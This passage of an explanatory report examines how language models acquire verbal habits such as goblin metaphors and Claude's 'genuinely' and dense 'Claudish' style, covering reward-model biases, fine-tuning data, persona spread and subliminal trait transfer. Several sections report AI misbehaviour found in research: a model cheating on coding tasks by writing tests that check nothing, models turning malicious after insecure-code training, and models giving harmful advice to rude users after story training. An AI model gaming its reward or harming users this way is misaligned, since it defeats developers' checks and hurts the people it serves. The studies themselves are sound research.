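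The result for "nuanced" also fits the theory poorly. Its eightyfold rise in Llama 3.2 was the largest of any word, yet when the high-scoring abstract contained it, raters chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, against 54.5% for the other pairs. According to the formula, training on such preferences would have made "nuanced" rarer. People may have become wary of the word by the time of the experiment, as Juzek and Ward suggest, or Meta's raters may have had different preferences. The word may also have come from another stage of training.

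Even for the other words, a preference of this size would probably not produce such large increases by itself. At β = 0.1, 52.4% corresponds to a factor of 2.6 for a whole group of words together. A factor of 80 would require a β of about 0.02 or a reward model that exaggerates the preference. Juzek and Ward did not train a model on their ratings, so they could not check whether the words would spread.

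They suggest that hurried raters may treat certain words as a sign of quality, because spotting a word is quicker than judging the content. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people under time pressure may rely on superficial features. This would explain why raters reward words that readers later complain about. The 2025 experiment doesn't test this explanation, since all participants worked under similar conditions. Age, region or dialect could also affect ratings.

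### How reward models exaggerate surface features

Reinforcement learning trains a language model to earn higher scores from the reward model, so a habit can also come from the reward model's errors in predicting what people prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested this for five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The researchers had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time. For each feature, they collected human choices on 100 pairs of answers and compared them with the scores of four reward models.

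The reward models disagreed with the majority of people more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time on lists, because people liked lists too. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

The researchers then looked at 2,500 examples from these reward models' training data. When only one of two answers contained jargon, human judges had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. These answers may have been better in other ways, but a reward model can still learn to reward the jargon itself. When the researchers added training pairs in which an answer with exaggerated jargon was rejected, the reward models' preference for jargon shrank considerably, which is good evidence that the bias depends on the data. The study covers only single questions in English,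 and its rewrites may have changed more than the intended feature.

Peng and colleagues tested whether reward models favor the Mandarin phrase "not X, but Y" by reordering it to "Y, not X" in existing answers, which keeps the content almost identical. Even when the context didn't call for the contrast, three of the five reward models preferred the original order in 68% to 77% of comparisons, excluding ties. A fourth preferred it less strongly, and the fifth preferred the reordered version. A developer's choice of reward model could therefore determine whether such a habit grows or shrinks.

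They also used two language models as judges. Claude Sonnet 5.5 preferred the original to a version without the rejected X, even when nothing in the context had suggested X. GPT-6.1 Sol had only a slight preference for the original. Neither judge's preference depended noticeably on whether the contrast was needed. In one case, a commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title included a sentence rejecting a view that nobody had put forward. The judge described the sentence as "slightly odd logically" but still favoured it for reading "smoothly and passionately".

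### The pull of familiar phrasing

Raters may also favour text because it is familiar. *OffsetBias* (2024) described a "familiar knowledge bias" in models that act as judges. When a task involves an idiom or a well-known fact, these models may choose the familiar text over the answer that follows the instructions. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar bias in people, which they call typicality bias and connect with psychological findings that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process.

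To measure this bias, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rate each answer for correctness and helpfulness. Both answers in a pair had the same correctness rating, but the one that a base model found more probable tended to be rated more helpful. They modeled the reward as the answer's true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, and estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. However, equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, so if clear answers are also more probable, part of the measured effect comes from raters reasonably preferring clarity.

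Putting such a reward into the formula raises the old probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, the power is 2, so an answer that was ten times as probable as an equally useful one becomes a hundred times as probable. Zhang and colleagues' estimate of α can't be used directly here, because they based it on the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Better reward modelling would not remove the effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the raters' bias towards conventional answers.

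Typicality bias explains stock openings and repeated jokes well, but it poorly explains the overuse of words that were rare to begin with. Llama's base version hardly ever used "nuanced", and a pull towards the most probable text should normally make such a word rarer. It should also make mentions of goblins rarer, unless the prompt already makes them likely, as a request to be nerdy might.

### Whether pretraining or example answers supply the habit

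Some evidence suggests that word habits begin before any judge is involved. Pretraining text is a less likely source than the example answers used in SFT, because Juzek and Ward's stand-ins for pretraining text did not overuse the focal words. Peng and colleagues tracked "not X, but Y" across the training stages of five families of open models. It became more frequent at SFT in all five, and rose again at DPO in the two families with a DPO checkpoint.

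They also found the phrase more often in the winning answers of two public preference datasets, by 14.7% in one and 26.5% in the other. If few pairs have the phrase in both answers, the judges picked the answer with the phrase roughly 53% and 56% of the time when only one had it. The formula can amplify slight preferences like these. But the comparison is observational, so it doesn't establish that the preferences caused the rise at DPO.

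*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tracked two families of open models through post-training, both as writers and as judges of short stories. Post-training made the stories easier for an unrelated base model to predict, by 7% to 9% in one family and about 24% in the other, and almost all of the change came during supervised fine-tuning. When the same models judged pairs of stories, their preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point, although with only ten story prompts, growth of up to about five points remains possible for the pairs that differed most. This counts against the idea that post-training teaches a model to favour its own predictable style when it judges other models. Human raters and dedicated reward models, which the study did not test, could still have such a preference.

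Studies disagree about which training stage most affects the variety of models' answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that SFT can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* helps explain the disagreement by comparing two versions of Olmo 3 trained with the same methods on different data. The version that learned from the reasoning of just two other models lost 62% of its variety in meaning at SFT and 4% at DPO. The version with more varied examples lost 38% at SFT and a further 23% at DPO. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with rewards for tasks such as mathematics and code, kept 93% on average. This suggests that reinforcement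 learning doesn't narrow a model's output much by itself, and that its effect depends on what the reward favours.

Variety in meaning is only loosely related to word habits. Stories written by the Olmo 3 version trained on reasoning were more alike in meaning than the base model's, but their vocabulary was more varied. A model can therefore lose variety in meaning without picking up a verbal tic, and the reverse is probably possible too.

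The formula also suggests that the two explanations are compatible. A word's new probability depends on its old probability as well as on the reward, and the reward can't raise the probability of a word that the model never writes. Reinforcement learning or DPO usually starts from the model that SFT produced. Suppose that the SFT examples raise "ballast" from 0.01% of answers to 0.1%, and that the reward then multiplies its odds by 20, which brings it to 2%. Without the examples it would have reached only 0.2%, and without the reward it would have stayed at 0.1%. Removing either cause would eliminate at least nine tenths of the habit, so it makes little sense to ask which one caused most of it.

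Separating the two causes in a real model takes an experiment. Peng and colleagues have proposed one but have not yet run it. They would start from a fixed SFT model, edit the phrase in the preference pairs that contain it, keep everything else the same, and repeat the training several times.

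## How a quirk spreads to other settings and later models

A habit that training strengthens in one setting can spread to other settings and to later models. OpenAI's goblins appeared outside the Nerdy personality and again in GPT-5.5. The simplest explanations are that a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, and that developers train new models on old models' answers. In experiments, researchers have also transferred traits through data that doesn't show them, and from fictional characters to an assistant. Transfer through hidden signals is fragile, though, and isn't needed to explain a habit as visible as the goblins.

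### From one prompt to others

A model uses the same parameters under every system prompt. Training that makes "ballast" more likely when the prompt asks for a sailor can therefore make the word more likely under every other prompt too. How much more likely depends on whether the model learned to write "ballast" in general or only when asked for a sailor.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested whether a quirk trained under one system prompt also appears under others. They instructed a language model to include the word "goblin" in every answer to a wide range of requests, then trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the answers. Each training run used a single system prompt, and the researchers repeated the training with 15 different prompts. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", Llama mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers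 under that prompt and in 50.5% under other prompts. For Qwen, the figures were 56.0% and 39.4%. The habit spread much less after training with a prompt called "Playful Mentor", where the rate under that prompt was 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under the others.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to a default persona, the helpful assistant that a model plays when it has no other instructions. They propose that this persona influences answers under every prompt, so training under a prompt close to the default changes answers under all of them. To measure how close each prompt was to the default, they ran 10,000 web texts through each model with each prompt, averaged the activations (the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text), and compared the averages with those for no system prompt. Across goblins and three other trained behaviours, the further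 a prompt was from the default, the more the behaviour tended to be limited to that prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

They also changed the distance deliberately by teaching a model, before the main training, to answer under Playful Mentor as it would with no system prompt. This shrank the gap between Playful Mentor and the other prompts from 26.0 to 5.6 points for sycophancy, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 points for goblins. Closeness to the default seems to matter, but it explains only a small part of why the goblins remained mostly confined to the playful prompt.

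Training can limit a quirk's spread even when the quirk is taught under a generic prompt. When Zhao and colleagues mixed the training data with answers that the original model had written without a system prompt, the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.0% in Qwen and from 50.5% to 5.4% in Llama. The rate rose slightly under the training prompt.

These runs used example answers, whereas OpenAI blamed a reward. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming tasks where it could cheat, because the grader accepted tests the model wrote itself, even if they checked nothing. After training under a prompt for programmers, the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. A rewarded behaviour can therefore spread fully to another prompt. Cheating probably differs from a word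 habit, however, because it earned the full reward on tasks the model couldn't solve.

Prompts that resemble the training prompt can also bring out a behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a model learned to write insecure code under a system prompt that called it malicious and evil. It rarely misbehaved with no system prompt, but "You are evil" brought the misbehaviour back, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that misbehaviour similarly spread beyond a context marked by an invented token. Prompts that mentioned "quarantine", "sandbox" or "simulation" mode increased it, although none contained the token. Such resemblance could explain why mentions of goblins rose more under ChatGPT's Quirky and Friendly personalities than under the default.

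### The persona selection account

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a broader explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many kinds of characters, because predicting a novel or a forum thread requires some understanding of the people in it. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant. To predict the effect of training on a prompt x and response y, they ask "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" and expect the Assistant to become more like that character.

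Training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior in unrelated settings. For example, models trained to write insecure code have also expressed a wish to harm people. One explanation is that a person who plants security holes is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more probable. When the user requests in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, the same code is evidence only that the Assistant follows instructions, and the broad effect disappears.

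The theory makes two predictions about quirks. First, related habits should appear together, including some that nobody rewarded. A character who blames a bug on goblins probably also likes puns and fantasy games, so rewarding mentions of goblins should produce more of both. OpenAI's tic words include trolls and ogres, which fits this prediction, but a reward that directly favoured creatures would also produce those words. An increase in puns would be better evidence if OpenAI could show that the reward didn't favour them.

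Second, a habit should spread less if developers requested it in the training prompt. This makes the goblin case hard to predict, because the Nerdy prompt included a request for playful language but not for goblins. A developer could test the theory by rewarding the same goblin metaphors under two prompts, one with a request for them and one without. If the theory is right, the habit should spread further after training without the request.

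In *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the theory, Anthropic is confident that the theory describes an important part of how assistants behave. Anthropic is less sure how complete the explanation is and whether it will hold as post-training becomes longer and more intensive.

### From one model's answers to the next model's examples

GPT-5.5 may have learned its habit of mentioning goblins from older models' rollouts in its supervised fine-tuning data. OpenAI notes that reusing rollouts as preference data can also reinforce a tic.

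A slight scoring preference for a word can compound over successive models. Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers, ten of which contain "ballast", and the developer keeps the highest-scoring ones as examples for the next model. If the scores slightly favour the word, the developer might keep three of the ten answers with "ballast" (30%) and 1,998 of the other 9,990 (20%). The odds of the word rise from 10:9,990 to 3:1,998, a 1.5-fold increase. If each new model copies its examples exactly, five such rounds multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. The word would then appear in about 0.75% of answers instead of 0.1%, which a reader might still not notice. After 20 rounds, it would appear in 77% of answers.

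The growth stops if the scores no longer favour the word, but the next model would keep roughly the rate it inherited. Fresh text can also limit the growth. Suppose that half of each round's examples come from writers who use "ballast" in 0.1% of their answers. If the old model's rate is p and the scores raise it to 1.5p, the new model's rate is about 0.5 × 1.5p + 0.5 × 0.1%. Over repeated rounds, the rate settles at 0.2%. With this factor of 1.5, the rate levels off early only if fresh text makes up more than a third of the examples, and otherwise the word keeps spreading until it is common.

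Real models don't copy their training examples exactly. Zhao and colleagues' models mentioned goblins in only 56% and 60% of answers after training on examples that were all meant to contain the word. Each round could therefore add less than the calculation suggests. OpenAI has not published how often goblins appeared in each round of its training, so outsiders can't check the growth factor.

Earlier training can also affect how far a later habit spreads. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins, first with no system prompt and then with one. The gap in goblin mentions between that prompt and others was 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without the first stage. The gap was smaller partly because the first stage had already put goblins into ordinary answers. But training on goblins first also reduced the gap for sycophancy, from 20.7 to 7.4 points. A developer who adds a new personality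 to a heavily trained model may therefore see more of that personality's habits under other prompts.

### Traits in data that does not show them

A developer can break the recycling loop by removing the examples that contain the word. Subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through data that doesn't visibly show it, raises the possibility that such a filter would not be enough. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

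1. Researchers give a model, called the teacher, a system prompt that tells it to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a fresh copy of the same model, called the student, on the remaining lists, without the cat prompt.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names cats more than it did before training, and may add a flourish such as "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. They found it in the open model Qwen2.5-7B only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

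The teacher and the student usually have to come from the same model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) attributes this to meaningless connections that the two copies share. For instance, a model's parameters might happen to link cats to certain digits, a link that a different model would lack. The method of biasing the teacher matters less. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) lists variants that worked when researchers fine-tuned the teacher, or used a prompted teacher only to select from existing preference data.

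It is less clear what the student learns. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that studies of preferences have used teachers that favour the trait, so they can't show whether the student acquires a liking for owls or only the concept of owls. The concept alone might be enough to pass on a stylistic quirk, because a model can mention goblins constantly without naming them as a favourite. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's.

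#### The steering-vector account

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, attribute the transfer to a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The teacher's vector was the difference between its average activations with the cat prompt and with a neutral prompt. The student's vector was the average change that training had made to its activations, and it pointed in a similar direction to the teacher's.

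To test whether the vectors caused the transfer, researchers removed the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote its numbers but kept the cat prompt. A student trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the change along a student's own vector after training removed more than half of the preference, so the vector explains much of the effect but not all of it.

The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals, comparing how well each animal's vector worked when added directly with how well the preference passed through numbers. In Qwen, the correlation was 0.752. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect when added directly, and those preferences didn't transfer. The researchers also steered teachers towards styles of writing. Pirate and Shakespearean speech passed to students. Gen-Z slang and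 baby talk did not, and the vectors had barely produced those styles in the teachers. So a style can pass through unrelated data, at least if a single direction in the activations can produce it.

The transfer depends on the training method. These experiments mostly used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. A higher LoRA rank means more added parameters. Nief and colleagues found that preferences for cats transferred best at rank 8 and those for eagles at rank 64, and that both were weaker at much higher ranks. The effect disappeared when they used full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter. Blank and colleagues also found no effect with full fine-tuning in Qwen, Llama 3.1 or Olmo 3. With LoRA, Blank and colleagues saw the transfer in Llama 3.1, but Nief and colleagues did not.

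Changing the system prompt can also hide most of a transferred quirk. In Nief and colleagues' tests, Qwen's baseline rate of mentioning wolves was 8.9%. After Qwen was trained with rank-32 LoRA on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, the rate was 50.4% under the system prompt used in training but 12.9% under an empty one. A developer who tested the student only with an empty system prompt would miss most of the change.

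#### The optimizer-state account

*Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (Xu, 2026) examines what happens after the biased data stops. Training software usually keeps a running average of recent gradients, the directions in which recent examples pushed the parameters. It uses this average, called the first moment, in later updates. Biased data can therefore keep changing a model for some time after the last biased example.

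Xu trained small models on numbers from either an owl-biased teacher or an unbiased one, then continued training both on other data. Copying only the optimizer's first moment (its running average of gradients) from the biased run to the unbiased one didn't change the model's output at first, but it caused a growing difference in the parameters as training continued. Copying both the first moment and the parameters reproduced almost all of the effect.

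The later data also determined the direction of the effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Xu continued training from the same point along three specially designed routes. The biased numbers changed the model's relative preference for owls by −0.658, +0.008 or +0.658 in log-probability, depending on the route. The three routes ranked in the same order in all 12 repetitions with Llama-3.2-1B. With ordinary data, Xu's calculation correctly predicted the sign of the effect on 42 routes in Qwen, including 13 where it was negative.

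If this holds in large models, an investigator who tests a checkpoint right after training on a suspect dataset may see no change, or a change that later training reverses. Xu's models had 135 million to 1.1 billion parameters, though, and the predictions became unreliable when there was little biased data.

#### Transfer through an AI judge's scores

In all these experiments, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote or selected. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a trait can pass through a judge's scores alone, without the student seeing any text the judge wrote. The students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and the judge scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to it. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model, prompted or further trained to favour one animal.

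Each run had a partner in which the judge favoured a different animal, for example tigers instead of elephants. This matters because all the judges share most of their preferences, such as a liking for typical lists, and these move both students. Kim and Choi estimated the effect of the first update on the gap between the students as

ΔS ≈ η Σ d(c) k(c)

where S is half the difference between the students' changes in preference, η is the size of the update and the sum runs over the answers c. The term d(c) is half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores for an answer. The term k(c) measures how much more likely that answer becomes when the student's preference shifts towards elephants. The trait passes on if the lists that the elephant judge scores higher tend to be lists with a positive k(c).

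The connection can be trivial. Judges preferred invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and naming an animal in the prompt biased them towards larger or smaller numbers. These biases largely persisted when the prompt told the judge to hate the animal, so the presence of the word may matter more than the attitude.

Kim and Choi tried 48 combinations of student, judge, list type and animal pair. Two failed a basic check of the lists, and 17 showed clear transfer after 80 updates. They then scored every answer with both judges and split the reward into the average of the two scores and half their difference. When they removed only the difference, the transfer disappeared in both combinations they tested, although the students changed just as much overall. This is strong evidence that the judges' differing preferences caused the transfer.

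However, the effects were tiny, typically changing the relative probability of two animal names by about 7%. The researchers tested choices in written answers for 12 combinations, and only two showed a shift, with weak evidence for both. No combination passed the test for transfer when the judge came from another model family or had 8 billion parameters.

The researchers then used judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Six of 12 combinations showed transfer at the end of training, but in two of them the student moved away from the judge's trait. The students' implied choices shifted by at most about one percentage point. An AI judge that favours goblins could in principle pass that preference on through unrelated tasks, but these results suggest that goblins in the scored answers would have a much larger effect.

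### From story characters to the assistant

A model can also pick up a trait that is plainly visible in its training data but belongs to someone other than the assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tested this by training GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6, an open model, on short synthetic stories about people, with no AI characters. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the helper is insulted and then gives subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of the rude conversations.

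Kimi-K2.6 could even pick up an attitude that no character stated. It read stories in which helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested that they enjoyed or disliked the work. When it later had to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task, it chose the spreadsheet task 66% of the time after stories with enthusiastic helpers, 43% after neutral stories, and 16% after stories with reluctant helpers.

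Characters that resembled the assistant had more influence on the trained model. In one set of stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. The trained model showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. A system prompt that made the model dismissive reversed this pattern, so the model had learned both habits.

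The closest parallel to the goblins came from stories in which helpers made odd comparisons to otters or octopuses when someone was confused. The characters differed only in their university, which the stories showed through details such as a branded cup. GPT-4.1 adopted the habit of characters from elite universities in 49.6% of conversations and the habit of the other characters in 21.7%. Nobody had trained the assistant to present itself as a Yale graduate, so a developer would have struggled to predict which characters it would resemble.

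These results only partly fit the persona selection account. It can explain why resemblance matters, but a story about a person who talks about bees gives no direct evidence about the Assistant's character. *Story Imprinting* suggests instead that the model matches situations by their internal representations, so it responds the same way when a helpful character's situation in a story is similar enough to the assistant's situation in a chat. Mixing in ordinary data may weaken the trait, though. Simple triggered habits survived mixing with ordinary chats, but in a base model, transfer was substantially weaker when the stories were part of a mixture resembling pretraining data.

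### How far the results carry over to deployed models

The evidence that quirks spread between prompts applies best to deployed assistants, since each assistant uses the same parameters across prompts and similar failures occur in commercial models. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a program that searches for prompts on which a model applies a normal habit where it doesn't fit. They tested Claude 4.5 models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. GPT-5.1 turned a list of suggestions for sunny, rainy and snowy days into Python code, apparently because the user had written "if" several times.

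The search found misplaced habits in every model, but its success rates don't measure how common those habits are, because it looks for prompts that trigger them. Still, the failures recurred across rewordings and repeated samples. Murray and colleagues reworded each of the top 45 prompts from a search in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version, and the average failure rate generally stayed in the tens of percent.

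The findings on subliminal learning are harder to apply to commercial training. The failures under full fine-tuning suggest that it would be weak or absent in a stage that updates every parameter. But OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the GPT-4.1 results could come from LoRA or another method. Kim and Choi's failures to produce transfer with other judges don't rule it out when a company uses an earlier version of a model to judge its successor. Blank and colleagues found that a vector from one version of Olmo 3 helped predict numbers written by another version, which suggests that closely related models share some of the necessary connections. They did not test whether a preference passed between the two.

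Story imprinting worked in GPT-4.1, a commercial model, so the effect isn't limited to small models. The main doubt is whether it would survive dilution. The researchers trained on thousands of similar stories, while a quirky character in a real training set would be mixed in with far more other text.

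## Competing explanations for the word habits of Anthropic's Claude

OpenAI could search its own rewards and training data for the source of the goblins. Anthropic has published no such investigation of its Claude models, so explanations of their habits rest on users' counts, an academic study and brief remarks by two employees. Users complain mostly about the words "genuinely" and "honestly", a dense technical style nicknamed Claudish, and unprompted advice to go to sleep. The explanation with the best evidence is the one for Claudish, which probably comes from training that favours short text or text written for other AI models. Anthropic's constitution, which describes Claude's intended character, may have contributed to the models' use of "genuinely", but no one has published an experiment that tests this, and the explanations for the sleep advice are only guesses.

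### When the habits appeared and how common they are

Complaints about "genuinely" and "honestly" were common by February 2026, when Anthropic's newest models were Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. One user remembered noticing "genuinely" in a few conversations with Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025. These are impressions, and without rates for each version it isn't clear when the habit began or how much it grew. Anthropic's instructions for the chat version of Claude reportedly told the model to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", which suggests the company had noticed the words too.

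Claudish became a frequent complaint a few months later. *Have you ever noticed Claudish speech?* (2026), a blog post from June, gives examples such as "the prior runs the other way" and tentatively credits the name to Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng mentions "gated on" and "load-bearing". A programmer might call a function load-bearing if the rest of the program depends on it. Deng points out that such terms already existed in technical fields. He finds Claude distinctive in how often it uses them, how it combines them and how much it compresses.

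Deng built a translator between Claudish and plain English, and *Compile by Training* (2026) reports that the translator completed 100,747 requests in its first 12 days. So many people recognised the style or were curious about it, but the number of requests doesn't measure how often Claude writes that way. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports that the marketing agency Graphite did a large count of overused words, but the count covered articles, and Claudish is mainly associated with coding.

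The sleep advice drew press attention in May 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found hundreds of people on Reddit who had reported receiving it over several months. Claude sometimes repeated the advice several times in one conversation. One user said it often came at about 8:30 in the morning. Most of these reports don't identify the model version, although one user elsewhere described Opus 4.6 repeatedly urging them to wrap up long discussions. Hundreds of complaints establish that the habit exists, but calculating its rate would require knowing how many conversations didn't include the advice.

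### Whether the constitution spread "genuinely"

Anthropic's current constitution, published on 22 January 2026, has about 30,000 words. A forum author counted 46 uses of "genuine" and "genuinely" in it, or about 1.5 per thousand words. At that rate, Claude would use one of them about once in every two 300-word answers, often enough for regular users to notice.

Another forum author ranked the constitution's words by how much more common they are there than in ordinary English. The top 50 included "genuinely" and "honesty" but not "honestly", so a commenter's count of 55 uses of "honestly" probably included "honest" and "honesty" too.

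Wording can pass from the constitution to the model in several ways. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic trains Claude on synthetic documents about the constitution, on example answers that demonstrate it, and with reinforcement learning. For one experimental set of example answers, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that section as closely as possible. In doing so, Claude could easily copy the section's vocabulary along with its principles.

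The trained model misbehaved in 19% of test scenarios without the rewriting and in about 1% with it. But Kutasov and colleagues measured conduct such as blackmail and did not report word counts. A judge that scores answers against the constitution during reinforcement learning could also favour answers that sound like the constitution, much as other reward models favour surface features.

#### The comparison of model versions

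The main argument for the hypothesis is that the habit seemed to get worse as the document grew. In late November 2025 Richard Weiss, a user, got Opus 4.5 to reproduce an earlier version of the document, about 10,000 words long, and Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed that it was real. Weiss couldn't get Opus 4, from May 2025, to reproduce anything similar. The forum author who ranked the words concluded that Opus 4.5 had trained on that shorter version and Opus 4.6 on the longer one, and that this explained why the habit had become so obvious.

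Replies to the posts raised several problems with this explanation. Anthropic has used some kind of constitution since at least late 2022, and may have lengthened it gradually. Nobody outside the company knows which draft it used for which model, and one commenter thought that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were probably trained on the same draft. Anthropic was also scaling up reinforcement learning at the time, which alone could have changed the model's language.

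The report about Sonnet 4.5 suggests that the habit is older than the published constitution, but it can't rule out an unpublished draft as the cause. Another commenter reported that Google's Gemini 3, and perhaps OpenAI's GPT-5, also overused "genuinely". If so, either the habit has a cause that several companies share, or some of Claude's text ended up in the other models' training data.

A more basic objection is that the influence could run the other way. If Claude helped write the constitution, its habit might explain the 46 uses. Some commenters were sure that a model had written much of the text. *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?* (cmart, 2026) takes the opposite view, that the constitution and Anthropic's other public writing don't sound like Claude. Neither side has the drafts, so both are judging by how the text sounds.

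The influence could also run both ways. An older Claude model could have put "genuinely" into a draft of the document about the model's character, and training on that draft could then have strengthened the habit in the next model. OpenAI proposed the same kind of loop for the goblins, but with recycled answers instead of a character document.

#### How to test the hypothesis

One forum author asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whether any wording in the constitution might have odd effects on its behaviour. Claude Code used forms of "genuine" ten times in about 1,000 words, and when asked for specific words, it listed "genuinely" first. This is weak evidence, because the question was about a document full of that word and because a model's account of which part of its training caused a habit is unreliable.

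The list of 50 words allows a better check. It also includes "broadly", "explicitly" and "insofar", which, like "genuinely", fit into answers on almost any subject. If training copies the constitution's vocabulary, Claude should overuse these words as well. If it overuses only "genuinely" and similar words, the hypothesis needs another reason why only those words spread, such as a judge that treats them as signs of sincerity.

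Anthropic could test whether the constitution's wording sustains the habit by replacing or deleting "genuinely" in it, regenerating the documents and rewritten answers, and repeating the training with everything else unchanged. If the new model used the word just as often, the wording could not be sustaining the habit. Outsiders could run a smaller version of the experiment with an open model, since the constitution is public and Kutasov and colleagues describe many of the steps. But the model that generates the documents must not have the habit itself, or it will put the word back into them.

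The constitution is a much less likely source of Claudish. cmart describes its prose as easy to read and almost conversational. Training a model to imitate it should, if anything, make the model's technical explanations looser.

### Kernion's account of Claudish

The most direct explanation of Claudish comes from Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* ("Anthropic engineer explains why Claude's writing got worse", 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the explanation he gave on 23 September. He had been asked why Opus 4.6 was the last Anthropic model to write well. The question's premise would date the decline to Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, or later.

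According to Kernion, Anthropic focused more on mathematics and code in the later models and also trained them extensively to write technical explanations for other AI models. He considers this training in writing for other models the main cause of Claudish. A language model has a far larger working memory than a person and picks up finer details, so text that suits it can be much too dense for a human reader. Kernion compared this to how people who talk only among themselves develop speech habits that outsiders struggle to follow.

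Suppose one model describes a software bug, a second model has to fix it, and the first model's reward depends on whether the fix works. The description "retry gated on a stale lock" might be enough for the second model. A human colleague would probably need to hear that the program tries again only once a certain lock is released, and that the lock is out of date. If no person reads the descriptions during training, the first model's reward is not reduced when the short version is harder to understand.

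But this only explains why training doesn't penalize dense writing. If the second model understood both versions equally well, the reward would not favor the short one. Something else must favor it, such as a length penalty, a limit on how much text a model can handle, or a reader that does better with dense text. Kernion's account suggests the last of these, but the report does not describe how Anthropic calculated the rewards.

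Kernion described the problem as a conflict between rewards that favour explanations models understand and rewards that favour explanations people understand. He said that the more a company trains on mathematics and code, the more it has to compensate by rewarding explanations that are clear and concise for people. He thought that Anthropic had found a better balance with Opus 5.5, though he did not claim that it wrote better than Opus 4.6.

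Kernion presumably knows what Anthropic trained on, so his explanation is better evidence than an outsider's guess, but he gives no data to support it. Anthropic could test it by repeating a stretch of training from the same checkpoint, with a human or a simulated human in place of the AI reader, and then comparing how the two models explain things to ordinary users. Outsiders could test another prediction fairly cheaply by giving people and models the same questions about dense and plain versions of an explanation. If Kernion is right, the dense version should lower people's accuracy a lot and models' accuracy very little.

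### Evidence that the dense style is real

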